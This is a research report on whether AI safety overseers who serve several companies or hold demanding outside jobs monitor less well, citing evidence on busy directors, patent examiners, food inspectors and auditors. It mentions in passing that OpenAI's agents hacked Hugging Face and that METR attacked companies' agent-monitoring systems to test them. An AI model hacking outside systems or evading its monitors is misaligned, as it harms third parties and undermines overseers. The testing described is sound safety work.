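# Does sharing safety overseers across AI companies weaken their monitoring?

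## Who oversees more than one AI company

Board members, trustees, outside testers and people who work for governments check AI companies for safety without managing them. They look for dangers such as models that could break into computer networks, act against their developers' wishes or help someone build a biological weapon. Some overseers serve several AI companies, while others serve only one but also have a demanding job elsewhere. Whether either arrangement makes them worse at checking is an open question. Most of the measured evidence comes from company boards, auditing and inspection, where the problem is much older.

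An overseer is a person or organisation outside a company's management whose job is to check the company's safety. A shared overseer does this for two or more AI companies at once. A company's board both monitors managers (checks what they do) and advises them (helps them decide). Monitoring takes time and independence, while advising depends more on experience, so a second post could make someone a worse monitor but a better adviser. A busy, or overboarded, director sits on many boards, which studies often define as three or more. Two companies have a board interlock when one person sits on both boards.

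Few outside organisations can assess the most capable ("frontier") AI models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build them. The Forum says that someone who reruns a developer's safety tests has to understand how the models work, know the subject under test (biology for biological weapons, security for cyberattacks), handle the statistics, and stay independent of the people who built the model. The shortage of qualified assessors makes sharing them tempting. The companies also face much the same risks, so an evaluator can use a test built for one company at the next. And because the field has no technical standards for these tests, results from different assessors are difficult to compare, a problem that companies can partly avoid by hiring the same one.

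### What each kind of overseer can see and stop

OpenAI has the best-known board safety committee. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board but, according to the Foundation, also covers the business's safety and security practices. At first the committee could only make recommendations. It later gained the power to supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay launches until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024.

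In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position by making its oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the for-profit board but may attend all its meetings and has access to the information it gets about safety decisions. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or forced changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective approval right over model releases. There is no public record of the committee using that right.

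Anthropic divides oversight between its board's safety and risk committee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but carries the right to choose directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, the trust can choose a majority of the board. The trustees can also remove those directors. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions and get advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

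Accounts differ on whether the trust can block company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can block important ones. When the trust launched, Anthropic described a right to notice but did not mention a veto. The LessWrong user loops (2026) presumes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the notice gives the trust time to act through the directors it has chosen.

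That route gave the trust less influence in autumn 2026 than the word "majority" suggests. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. In early October that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees still matter because they choose directors who could stop a release, but their influence over any particular model is indirect. Anyone assessing how closely Anthropic's overseers watch its models therefore has to look at the directors as well.

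A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety claims. Two of the best known are METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum divides this work into three functions. An evaluator may confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method and reasoning, test the model using its own methods, or provide expertise and extra staff during a busy period of testing. The third function is closer to advising than to monitoring.

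Evaluators depend on the company for access. To repeat a developer's tests, an evaluator may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often difficult to achieve. Some companies now give evaluators much more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, with a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. But greater access doesn't give evaluators a veto. According to the Forum, the developer decides when and how deeply to involve assessors, and it still makes the final decision, informed by their recommendations.

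Governments run their own testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates frontier models, including for abilities that affect national security. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge that companies lack, which matters most in tests related to weapons. It is harder to establish whether they have the power to stop anything. In summer 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check what it lets officials demand or delay.

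The last kind of overseer is the part-time risk officer, who looks after a company's risk controls for a few days a month and may do the same for other companies. Small financial firms use them for compliance work. No prominent frontier AI company is known for relying on one, and the role matters here mainly because evidence from finance bears on it. A risk officer would probably see more of a company's daily work than a trustee does, but could stop only what the contract and the managers allow them to stop.

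### Who holds the posts

The table lists the members of OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trust, and the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, and the month of the source naming each one. The OpenAI Foundation's September 2026 announcement confirms the chair and one new member of OpenAI's committee. The other three names come from Fortune's 2024 list, and O'Brien still counted four members in November 2025. If none of those four has left, the committee now has five members. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) named the trustees in October, when one of the trust's five places was vacant. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the listing, names the two members of the board committee.

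| Body | Member | Other work or background | Named as member in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of the machine learning department, Carnegie Mellon University | September 2026 |
| | Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser, CAISI | September 2026 |
| | Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | November 2025 |
| | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive, Quora | September 2024 |
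| | Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel, Sony | September 2024 |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | October 2026 |
| | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | October 2026 |
| | Ben Bernanke | Fellow, Brookings Institution; former Federal Reserve chair | October 2026 |
| | Christopher Stubbs | Professor of astrophysics, Harvard University | October 2026 |
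| Anthropic board safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive, Novartis | October 2026 |
| | Chris Liddell | Former White House official | October 2026 |

### Four patterns of sharing

Few people appear to oversee safety at two rival AI companies at once. Nobody in the table sits on a safety body at both companies. Two companies are a small sample, but they are direct competitors with unusually visible safety bodies, so an overlap would be easy to spot. The closest current case is Christiano, who serves on OpenAI's committee while advising CAISI, a government body that tests models from across the industry. Because of the conflict of interest, he recuses himself at CAISI from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

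Moving from one company to another is much more common. Christiano is again the clearest example, since he was one of the Anthropic trust's first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains. A person who moves in this way brings what they learned at the first company, and perhaps some loyalty to it, but does not have to split a working week between rivals.

Some overseers also take jobs at the companies they oversaw. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor by its normal process.

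Such moves look routine among technical staff. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, describes their careers. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he later served as the company's technical contact for METR during an investigation. Three people who wrote a letter together are not a random sample, but their careers show how closely connected the people who test a company can be to the staff METR or Apollo would deal with inside it.

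Eight of the eleven people in the table had other work alongside their oversight role when the reports named them, and four of those eight were running an organisation. The most striking example is Narasimhan, who is one of the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee and also the chief executive of one of the world's largest drug companies. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment also listed seats on the University of Chicago's board of trustees, Harvard Medical School's board of fellows and the board of the American drug industry's trade association. The company wanted him for his record of bringing new medicines safely through heavy regulation, but his career in that industry also limits the time he has for the committee.

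His case also shows a weakness in studies of busy directors, which mostly measure busyness by counting seats on company boards. By that measure, a retired executive with three directorships is busy and a chief executive with one outside directorship is not, although the chief executive probably has less time to spare. The same problem applies to Shah and Fontaine, who run their own organisations and oversee Anthropic on the side. Evidence based on counting seats will fit AI overseers only loosely, because most of their competing work is not on boards.

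Kolter combines an outside job with a possible link to OpenAI's rivals. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography from 2025, lists four posts together:

- member of OpenAI's board and chair of its safety committee
- professor and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon
- co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company
- chief expert at Robert Bosch, the engineering company

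The Foundation's announcement confirms the first post for September 2026, and O'Brien confirmed the second for November 2025. The source for the Gray Swan and Bosch posts is the biography, and they may have changed since. The Gray Swan post is the most relevant to sharing overseers, because AI developers are natural customers for a company that secures AI systems. If a competitor of OpenAI buys from Gray Swan, then Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, has a professional tie to one of that competitor's suppliers. This tie would be much weaker than an interlock, because it gives him no seat at the competitor and no duty to oversee it. He could still carry knowledge between the two companies, and his interests might be divided in a way that a count of board seats would not show.

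Testing organisations ordinarily work with many companies. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models. It has looked for weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic each use to monitor their own AI agents by attacking those systems. In 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR also works with government bodies. It is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

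OpenAI's embedded assessors extend this pattern to overseers who work inside the companies. The scheme's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI evidently expects the people involved to have ties elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will also accept embedded evaluators. Unless the supply of qualified organisations grows quickly, some will probably work inside both companies.

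## How extra board seats affect a director's monitoring

Directors spent an average of 228 hours on each company board seat in 2011, according to the National Association of Corporate Directors, cited in *Going Overboard?* (Cashman, Gillan and Jun, 2012). At that rate, three seats take about 680 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job.

The effect of this workload on monitoring is hard to measure because of what economists call a selection problem. Companies look for directors who have done well elsewhere, so those with the most seats are probably more talented than average as well as busier. Comparing busy directors with less busy ones therefore mixes the effects of talent and workload. If a company with busy directors does well, they may have enough time for the job, or they may be talented enough to manage without it.

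Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, studied 23,673 directors of 3,190 companies in 1995. Directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to have gained a new one, which suggests that talented directors are offered more seats. Only about 6% of directors held three or more, and around half of those directors' seats were at very large companies. A simple comparison of directors with many seats and directors with few therefore reflects differences in company size as well as talent.

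### Why the early studies disagreed

Ferris and his co-authors examined whether directors with many seats neglect their duties, for example by avoiding committees, which take extra time. In a sample of 200 very large companies, outside directors with three or more seats sat on more committees than other outside directors (an average of 1.7 against 1.4) and had more committee meetings to attend (6.4 a year against 5.4).

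The same study also compared each of 133 companies that faced securities fraud lawsuits between 1996 and 1998 with a company in the same industry that did not. Outside directors held an average of 1.98 seats at the companies facing lawsuits and 1.86 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither result shows that busy directors monitor as well as other directors. The committee figures come from company filings, which list who sits on each committee and how often it meets. They show which directors a company relies on, but not how carefully those directors prepare, and Ferris and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe effort. Selection could produce the same pattern, since a company that recruits a well-regarded director will want that person on its important committees. The fraud test is limited because a lawsuit is only an allegation, and a sample of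 133 companies could easily miss a moderate effect.

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, reached a different conclusion from data on 508 large industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more seats, which was true of about a fifth of boards. Companies with busy boards had a return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns) about 0.24 percentage points lower. Their market-to-book ratio, which compares the value investors put on a company with the value in its accounts, was 0.04 lower. These effects are modest, since an earlier study had linked a similar drop in the ratio to adding a ninth director to a board of eight.

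The finding about chief executives is better evidence about monitoring, because replacing a failing chief executive is one of the few things a board does in public view. When a company's profitability fell by 50% relative to its industry, the chief executive's chance of being forced out rose by about 3.5 percentage points if most outside directors were not busy, but by only 0.6 points if most were. Even on boards where outside directors were in the majority, the increases were 6.9 points without busy directors and 1.5 points with them, so independence did not make up for the lack of time. The data included only 58 forced departures, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

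Part of the disagreement came from what the researchers counted. Ferris's team mainly used the average number of seats per director, which one very busy director can raise. Fich and Shivdasani give the example of MGM Grand, whose three outside directors averaged 3.66 seats in 1993 because one had eight. Clorox had a lower average, 2.66, but half of its outside directors held three or more. When Fich and Shivdasani used the average in their own data, they found no significant link with company value either. They argued that the earlier tests had too little statistical power, partly because those tests used a single year of data and did not allow for lasting differences between companies.

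For a committee, counting the share of busy members seems better, because colleagues can cover for one overstretched member but not for most of the group. Small committees have fewer members who can cover, and one overstretched member would make up half of Anthropic's two-member safety and risk committee.

The two teams also disagreed about how investors react to appointments. Ferris's team found that share prices rose by 2.12% when a company with no busy directors appointed its first. Fich and Shivdasani calculated from the same published averages that prices must have fallen by 1.22% at companies that already had one. Their calculation is shaky because it treats the 41 first appointments as part of a larger group of 84, whereas Ferris's team describes two separate groups, both with positive returns.

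Cashman and colleagues later reproduced both sides of the dispute with data from 1999 to 2008. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of very large US companies, those with more busy directors had lower market values relative to their assets. Among smaller companies, those with more busy directors had higher values. But when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, having more busy directors was associated with lower value in both groups, by about 2% for each additional busy director. Successful small companies may find it easier to attract sought-after directors, which would make busy directors seem beneficial when companies are compared with each other.

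Their study also tested the usual cutoff of three seats, which gave the most consistent results. With a cutoff of two, only one of four performance measures showed a significant effect. That is mildly reassuring about an overseer with two board seats and few other commitments. But the estimated loss of value was larger, though imprecise, for busy directors who were also executives at their own companies.

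Cashman's team could not determine the direction of causation, because a struggling company might appoint well-connected directors to help it recover. The team found similar results when it used busyness from earlier years, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Changing the workload but not the director

Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't hold directors' ability fixed. Hauser notes in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* that most changes in how busy a board is come from changes in its membership, so ability and workload change together. A better test would use an event that changes the same director's workload for reasons unrelated to the company under study.

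**Deaths of fellow directors.** Suppose a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and a colleague on A's board dies. If the two served on the same committee, the director has to take over some of the colleague's work. B will probably then get less of the director's time, even though nothing has changed at B and the director is as able as before. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel call this an attention shock in *Distracted Directors*.

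They found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which gave them 2,551 companies in B's position. For 843 of them, the shared director had served on a committee with the person who died. The rest formed the control group. Their directors had also lost a colleague, but had no committee work to take over.

Company B's shares fell by an average of 1.55% when the death was sudden and the two directors had shared a committee. The change in the control group was 0.19%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The falls were larger when the directors were already busy, when the shared committee was the audit committee (which oversees the accounts) and when company B was young. A smaller test using the deaths of 189 chief executives gave similar results.

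A share price shows what investors expect, so a fall doesn't prove that anyone monitored less. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies later reported lower-quality earnings and paid their chief executives more, as one would expect if their boards were checking less closely. Grief could explain part of the effect, because people who serve on the same committee may be closer than other directors. A death also creates unplanned work, whereas someone who accepts a second post can rearrange other commitments first. The estimate may therefore overstate the harm from an ordinary second seat.

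Hauser studied directors who lost board seats through mergers. When one company buys another, most directors of the acquired company lose their seats. They then have less to do outside any other boards they serve on. Among S&P 1500 companies, a director's loss of one outside seat was associated with a temporary increase of about 0.3% in return on assets, or nearly $6 million in operating income for the median company.

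In the following year, the directors were also about 4% more likely than other directors to join a committee on each of their remaining boards, and about 3% more likely to become chair of one. This helps explain the earlier finding that busy directors do more committee work than others. Companies give committee posts to people they rate highly, but those people take on even more when they have fewer seats.

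A merger might improve a director's work for reasons other than the time it frees, such as experience of a big transaction. To test this, Hauser compared lost boards by distance. If the freed time explains the gains, losing a faraway board should help more, because it also saves travel. The gains were larger when the lost board was far away, and Hauser found no sign from bids that later collapsed that the merger process itself was responsible. The study does not settle whether companies should share directors less, because Hauser measured the harm from an extra seat with the board's membership held constant and did not weigh it against the contacts and expertise that a shared director brings.

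**Illness, awards and crises elsewhere.** Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, collected a wider range of distractions at S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2013. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others came from another company where the director had an important role:

- a takeover or the sale of part of the business
- the illness or replacement of a chief executive
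- an investigation into financial misconduct
- falling profits, a falling share price or financial distress

A director counted as distracted if such events lasted at least half of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter for illness. About 22% of independent directors met this test in a typical year.

Distraction raised the chance that a director would miss at least a quarter of board meetings by 1.2 percentage points, half the baseline rate of 2.4% among independent directors. Companies with more distracted directors were also less profitable and less valuable. The pattern of effects is what one would expect if directors' work matters. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted director sat on the audit committee, and distractions to outside directors with ties to the company had no significant effect.

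The most common distraction, present in about seven in ten cases, was a falling share price at another company. This weakens the evidence, because a poor director might do badly at both companies, or the same slump might hit both. Masulis and Zhang excluded companies with major business links to each other, and found consistent results for personal distractions and for events that did not reflect badly on the director. The awards are a particularly useful check, since winning one takes up time without suggesting that the director is incompetent.

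They also partly address the worry that people adapt to a permanent workload. If directors who had been distracted for three years running had learned to cope, leaving them out should have made the effects stronger, but it did not. Wang Renjie and Verwijmeren, who studied shifts in how directors divide their attention between boards, likewise found that distracted directors put less time and energy into monitoring.

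The three main designs rely on different events and have different flaws, but all suggest that the same director monitors less well when busier elsewhere, at least when nothing learned there helps in return. The effect of one seat on an average company's finances is small. The larger concern for AI is that if someone oversaw two AI companies and one had a serious incident, the other would lose much of that person's attention. Other work could also distract an overseer with only one board seat. Narasimhan, for example, would have less time for Anthropic's committee in a year when a large acquisition or an investigation kept him busy at Novartis.

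### Which company gets the attention

Directors with several seats don't divide their effort equally. Masulis and Mobbs (2014) argue in *Independent director incentives* that directors work hardest where their reputation has most to gain or lose, which is usually at the largest company. Using S&P 1500 data from 1997 to 2006, they ranked each director's boards by the companies' market value. Directors missed more than a quarter of meetings 2.13% of the time at their highest-ranked company and 3.08% at their lowest-ranked.

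The gap remained after Masulis and Mobbs controlled for company size, so the same company can get more from a director for whom it is the best seat than from one for whom it is the worst. The number of other seats a director held had no significant effect on attendance once they controlled for the ranking.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked at cases where one of a director's companies shrank, moving another up the director's ranking. The director then missed fewer meetings at the company that had moved up, compared with colleagues on the same board. Directors were also more likely to serve on the audit or pay committee of a prestigious company, and quicker to leave a less prestigious one when its results got worse.

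Attendance is a crude measure. Companies have to report only directors who miss more than a quarter of meetings, and the data don't show whether directors read the documents. Other results suggest that effort varies too. Boards were more likely to remove a chief executive after poor results when more of their independent directors ranked the company highly. A follow-up, *Independent Director Reputation Incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2013), found that companies ranked highly by more of their independent directors also took fewer actions that harmed shareholders.

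Smaller AI companies have the most to lose from this. Someone who sat on the safety committees of both a leading developer and a start-up would probably give the start-up less effort, and would be more likely to leave it when it ran into trouble and most needed an overseer. A company's market value is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small developer can release a capable model with few employees to check it, so an outside overseer may matter more there than at a large company with its own safety teams.

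The same concern for reputation could help at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their safety bodies are prominent enough that an obvious failure would badly damage a member's reputation, so overseers with other jobs might neglect those jobs first. But concern for reputation leads overseers to focus on problems that outsiders will notice, and much of an AI safety committee's work is confidential.

### When one board has too much to do

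A director with no other commitments can still run out of time. In *Board Overload*, Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) interviewed board members and examined S&P 500 companies' filings, director surveys and the growing list of subjects that regulators expect boards to oversee, from money laundering to data security. A typical board has about ten members and meets about eight times a year, and neither figure has changed much as boards' duties have grown.

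Directors of large companies may get hundreds of pages to read before a meeting. When they have too much to take in, they rely more on mental shortcuts and are less willing to learn about unfamiliar subjects. Shapira and colleagues think the board's time together is an even tighter limit than how much each director can absorb. Even ten well-prepared directors share one agenda, and a subject gets proper scrutiny only if they discuss it together. Boards hesitate to drop anything that the law requires or that is in the news, so other subjects get less time. Shapira and colleagues give product safety as one example.

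This matters for AI companies because most of the technical risks are unfamiliar to people from business, law or government. A separate safety committee sets aside some time for these risks, which is an advantage over leaving safety to the full board. But the full board may still have to discuss the committee's concerns and act on them, and it will have more to do as the company grows. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, for instance, will bring the duties of a public company, including closer oversight of financial reporting.

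Extra roles on one board can have the same effect as seats on other boards. In *The Effect of Board Leadership Roles and Committee Responsibilities on Governance Effectiveness*, Gai and Cheng found that giving directors more leadership roles and committee assignments can weaken governance. However, serving on a more varied set of committees can strengthen it by helping directors decide what to focus on. Keeping safety specialists off all other committees might therefore save them time but leave them knowing less about the company.

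Two overseers with the same outside board seats may have very different amounts of time for safety, depending on what else their boards have to deal with. Limiting outside seats would do little to free up time for safety on a board whose agenda is already full.

### Why profits and share prices say little about safety

Research on whether companies with busy directors have more injuries, product recalls or major accidents would be more useful, but there is very little of it. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 sources on boards and workplace safety. None showed how much a board's activities affect safety, or tested how they might affect it. Many were guidance on what boards should do, without supporting data.

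Their literature search ended in 2017, and some later work has looked at accidents directly. Roddel (2025) describes University of Notre Dame research that found fewer accidents and injuries at companies with more women on their boards. This suggests that researchers can link a board's membership to safety outcomes, but it isn't evidence about the effects of workload.

Company value and profit are poor measures of how well directors oversee safety. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a catastrophe could harm millions of people who own no shares, so a share price reflects only part of the damage. Investors also can't react to a danger they don't know about. A company that cuts back on safety testing may look more profitable until something goes wrong.

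The small average effect of an extra seat on profits also doesn't show that the effect on catastrophic risk is small. Masulis and Zhang's analysis of company performance covers 12,524 company-years (one company observed for one year). If a disaster struck one company in 10,000 each year, a sample of that size would contain about one disaster, which is too few to detect an effect even if busy directors doubled the risk.

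Boards also have difficulty judging safety at their own companies. Martin (2026), in *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety*, argues that workplace safety programmes focus on past injuries, which are poor predictors of future deaths. The rate of workplace deaths has stayed roughly flat despite a decade of safety efforts. A lack of serious incidents so far could falsely reassure an AI company's directors in the same way, and a director short of time is probably more likely to accept a clean record without asking what could still go wrong.

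Evidence about what directors do applies to AI companies better than evidence about profits, because attendance, committee work and willingness to remove a failing chief executive all bear directly on monitoring. The closest parallel is probably accounting quality. Much like a safety committee, an audit committee has to check technical claims by managers who know more than its members do and may prefer to present good news. Accounting quality got worse mainly when the distracted director sat on the audit committee, so a director who is short of time is likely to do more harm on a safety committee than elsewhere on the board.

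## Workload and quality among auditors, inspectors and part-time compliance officers

Third-party evaluators work more like auditors or inspectors than like directors, who mostly discuss what managers present. Inspections also leave better records. Patent examiners grant or refuse each application, and food inspectors write down how many violations they find, so researchers can see whether the same person finds less when time is short.

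### Less time for each patent application

The US Patent Office must grant a patent unless the examiner can give a legal reason for refusing it. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions, writing the decision and exchanging arguments with the applicant. The office sets the time allowed according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15%.

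In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure what happens when examiners have less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office closed between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different pay grades, so lasting differences in skill or strictness between examiners can't explain the results. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners weren't getting easier ones.

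Grant rates rose with every promotion that reduced the time allowed. The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, next to the change in grant rates across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours allowed for an AI application | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 |
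| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 |

These are large increases, given that examiners granted 68% of all applications. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted separately for years of experience, the rise from GS-7 to GS-14 was smaller, at 10.3 points, but still substantial. They estimated that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

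The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Some inventors also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Among these inventions, US patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those they granted at GS-7.

Examiners mainly cut back on slow work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than showing that a single document already describes all of it. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell as examiners were promoted, while other kinds of rejection roughly held steady. A rushed AI evaluator might similarly keep running the standard tests but spend less time working out whether several minor oddities point to a serious problem.

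Lighter supervision could explain part of the result, because examiners gain the right to sign off their own decisions at the highest grades. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might informally relax their oversight after those promotions too, but they think lack of time is the better explanation, since an examiner who was slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections.

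Examiners did partly adjust. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than on arrival at that grade. Masulis and Zhang, by contrast, found no sign that directors coped better after three distracted years. Examiners repeat much the same task hundreds of times, which probably makes it easier to learn shortcuts that don't sacrifice quality, whereas an evaluator faces new models and new kinds of test every few months.

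The patent system also shows that the effect of rushed checking depends on the default outcome. An application succeeds unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it, so haste leads to more approvals. Outside testing of AI models works in a similar way, since the developer can release a model if the evaluator reports nothing serious. If a company instead needed an evaluator's approval before each release, a shortage of time might cause delays, although a busy evaluator could still approve a model without looking closely.

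### How an inspector's day affects the results

Food-safety inspectors face a different kind of time pressure, because they fit several visits into a day. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, a county in Illinois and a county in New Jersey. In an earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), they described comparing visits by the same inspector to the same business on different occasions. The data covered 86 inspectors and 3,399 businesses. Inspectors told the researchers that they sometimes miss violations but don't invent them, so a lower violation count suggests a less thorough inspection.

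Restaurant inspectors found 3.73% fewer violations per visit for each hour they had already spent on inspections that day. They also found 5.0% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. An average visit turned up about 2.4 violations, so the differences at any one restaurant are small, but they affect every inspector's working day.

The two effects seem to have different causes. As the day went on, inspectors made shorter visits and found fewer violations per hour, which is consistent with tiredness. When a visit was likely to run late, they shortened it by about 4% but kept finding violations at about the same rate, so they were probably hurrying to finish.

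Ibanez and Toffel used each restaurant's previous record to check whether inspectors were saving the cleanest restaurants for last. Inspectors visited restaurants with more past violations very slightly later in the day, which would make the real effect of a long day harder to detect.

Inspectors under pressure to finish seem to have kept up the most important checks. They recorded about 6% fewer minor violations on visits likely to run late, but there was no clear drop in critical ones, which are more directly linked to illness. Tiredness affected both kinds, with recorded minor violations falling by 4.3% and critical ones by 2.9% for each hour already spent on inspections, although the second estimate is less certain.

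An AI evaluation can last for weeks, so the hourly figures don't apply to it. Deadline effects are more relevant, because an evaluator may have to finish before a planned release. Food inspectors in a hurry can concentrate on the violations they know are critical. AI evaluators have no comparable agreed list, so they might skip a test that would have revealed a new danger.

Ibanez and Toffel also found that each extra violation at one business led the inspector to cite about 1.7% more violations at the next. If the first business had become noticeably worse since its previous inspection, the inspector cited about 8% more at the next. A noticeable improvement had no clear effect. The influence of a visit weakened as the inspector made further visits.

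Sharing evaluators could make them more vigilant, since someone who has just found serious problems at one AI company may look harder at the next, a prompt that an evaluator working with only one company lacks. But the second company's result would then depend partly on which company the evaluator assessed first. An evaluator arriving from a company with few problems may be less suspicious than the evidence warrants.

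Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the influence of earlier visits doubled. Removing the scheduling effects alone would produce a smaller increase.

Inspectors also cited about 11% fewer violations at businesses they had visited before, even though they stayed slightly longer. The inspectors may have become too trusting, but the businesses may also have learned what that inspector looks for and fixed those problems. The same uncertainty would apply to an evaluator who reported fewer problems in each new model from the same developer.

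### Why it matters whether auditors choose their workload

An audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts, usually has several clients. Many of them close their accounts on the same date, so their audits overlap. An evaluator would have a similar problem if several AI developers wanted tests of new models in the same month.

Most studies have found that busier audit partners do worse audits. Sundgren and Svanström (2014), in *Auditor-in-Charge Characteristics and Going-concern Reporting*, studied going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, and linked heavier workloads to poorer auditing. Gul, Ma and Lai (2017), in *Busy Auditors, Partner-Client Tenure, and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among Chinese partners with more listed clients between 2000 and 2009. The link was stronger when the partner was new to the client.

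China is a good place to study this because every listed company ends its financial year on 31 December. In *Does Audit Partner Workload Compression Affect Audit Quality?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) measured each senior partner's year-end workload as the total audit fees from that partner's listed clients. Partners with heavier loads were less likely to issue a modified opinion, which auditors use to state reservations about the accounts, and more likely to publish their reports late. Their clients more often reported very small profits, a common warning sign because managers facing a small loss may adjust the accounts to avoid showing it.

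However, regulators were no more likely to punish the busier partners. Chen and colleagues concluded that overworked auditors probably concentrate on the riskiest areas, so quality falls slightly but major fraud doesn't result. This is consistent with food inspectors still finding critical violations when they were in a hurry. But regulators can punish only the failures they discover, so the lack of extra penalties is fairly weak evidence that nothing serious went wrong.

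A second reviewer inside the audit firm can also be too busy to check the work properly. Chen and colleagues cite the US audit regulator's 2011 inspections of 213 firms, which covered parts of about 820 audits. The inspectors found that firms might not be carrying out their internal quality reviews properly, partly because senior partners gave those reviews too little time or did them late. Adding another reviewer to an AI evaluation would help less if that person were just as busy as the first.

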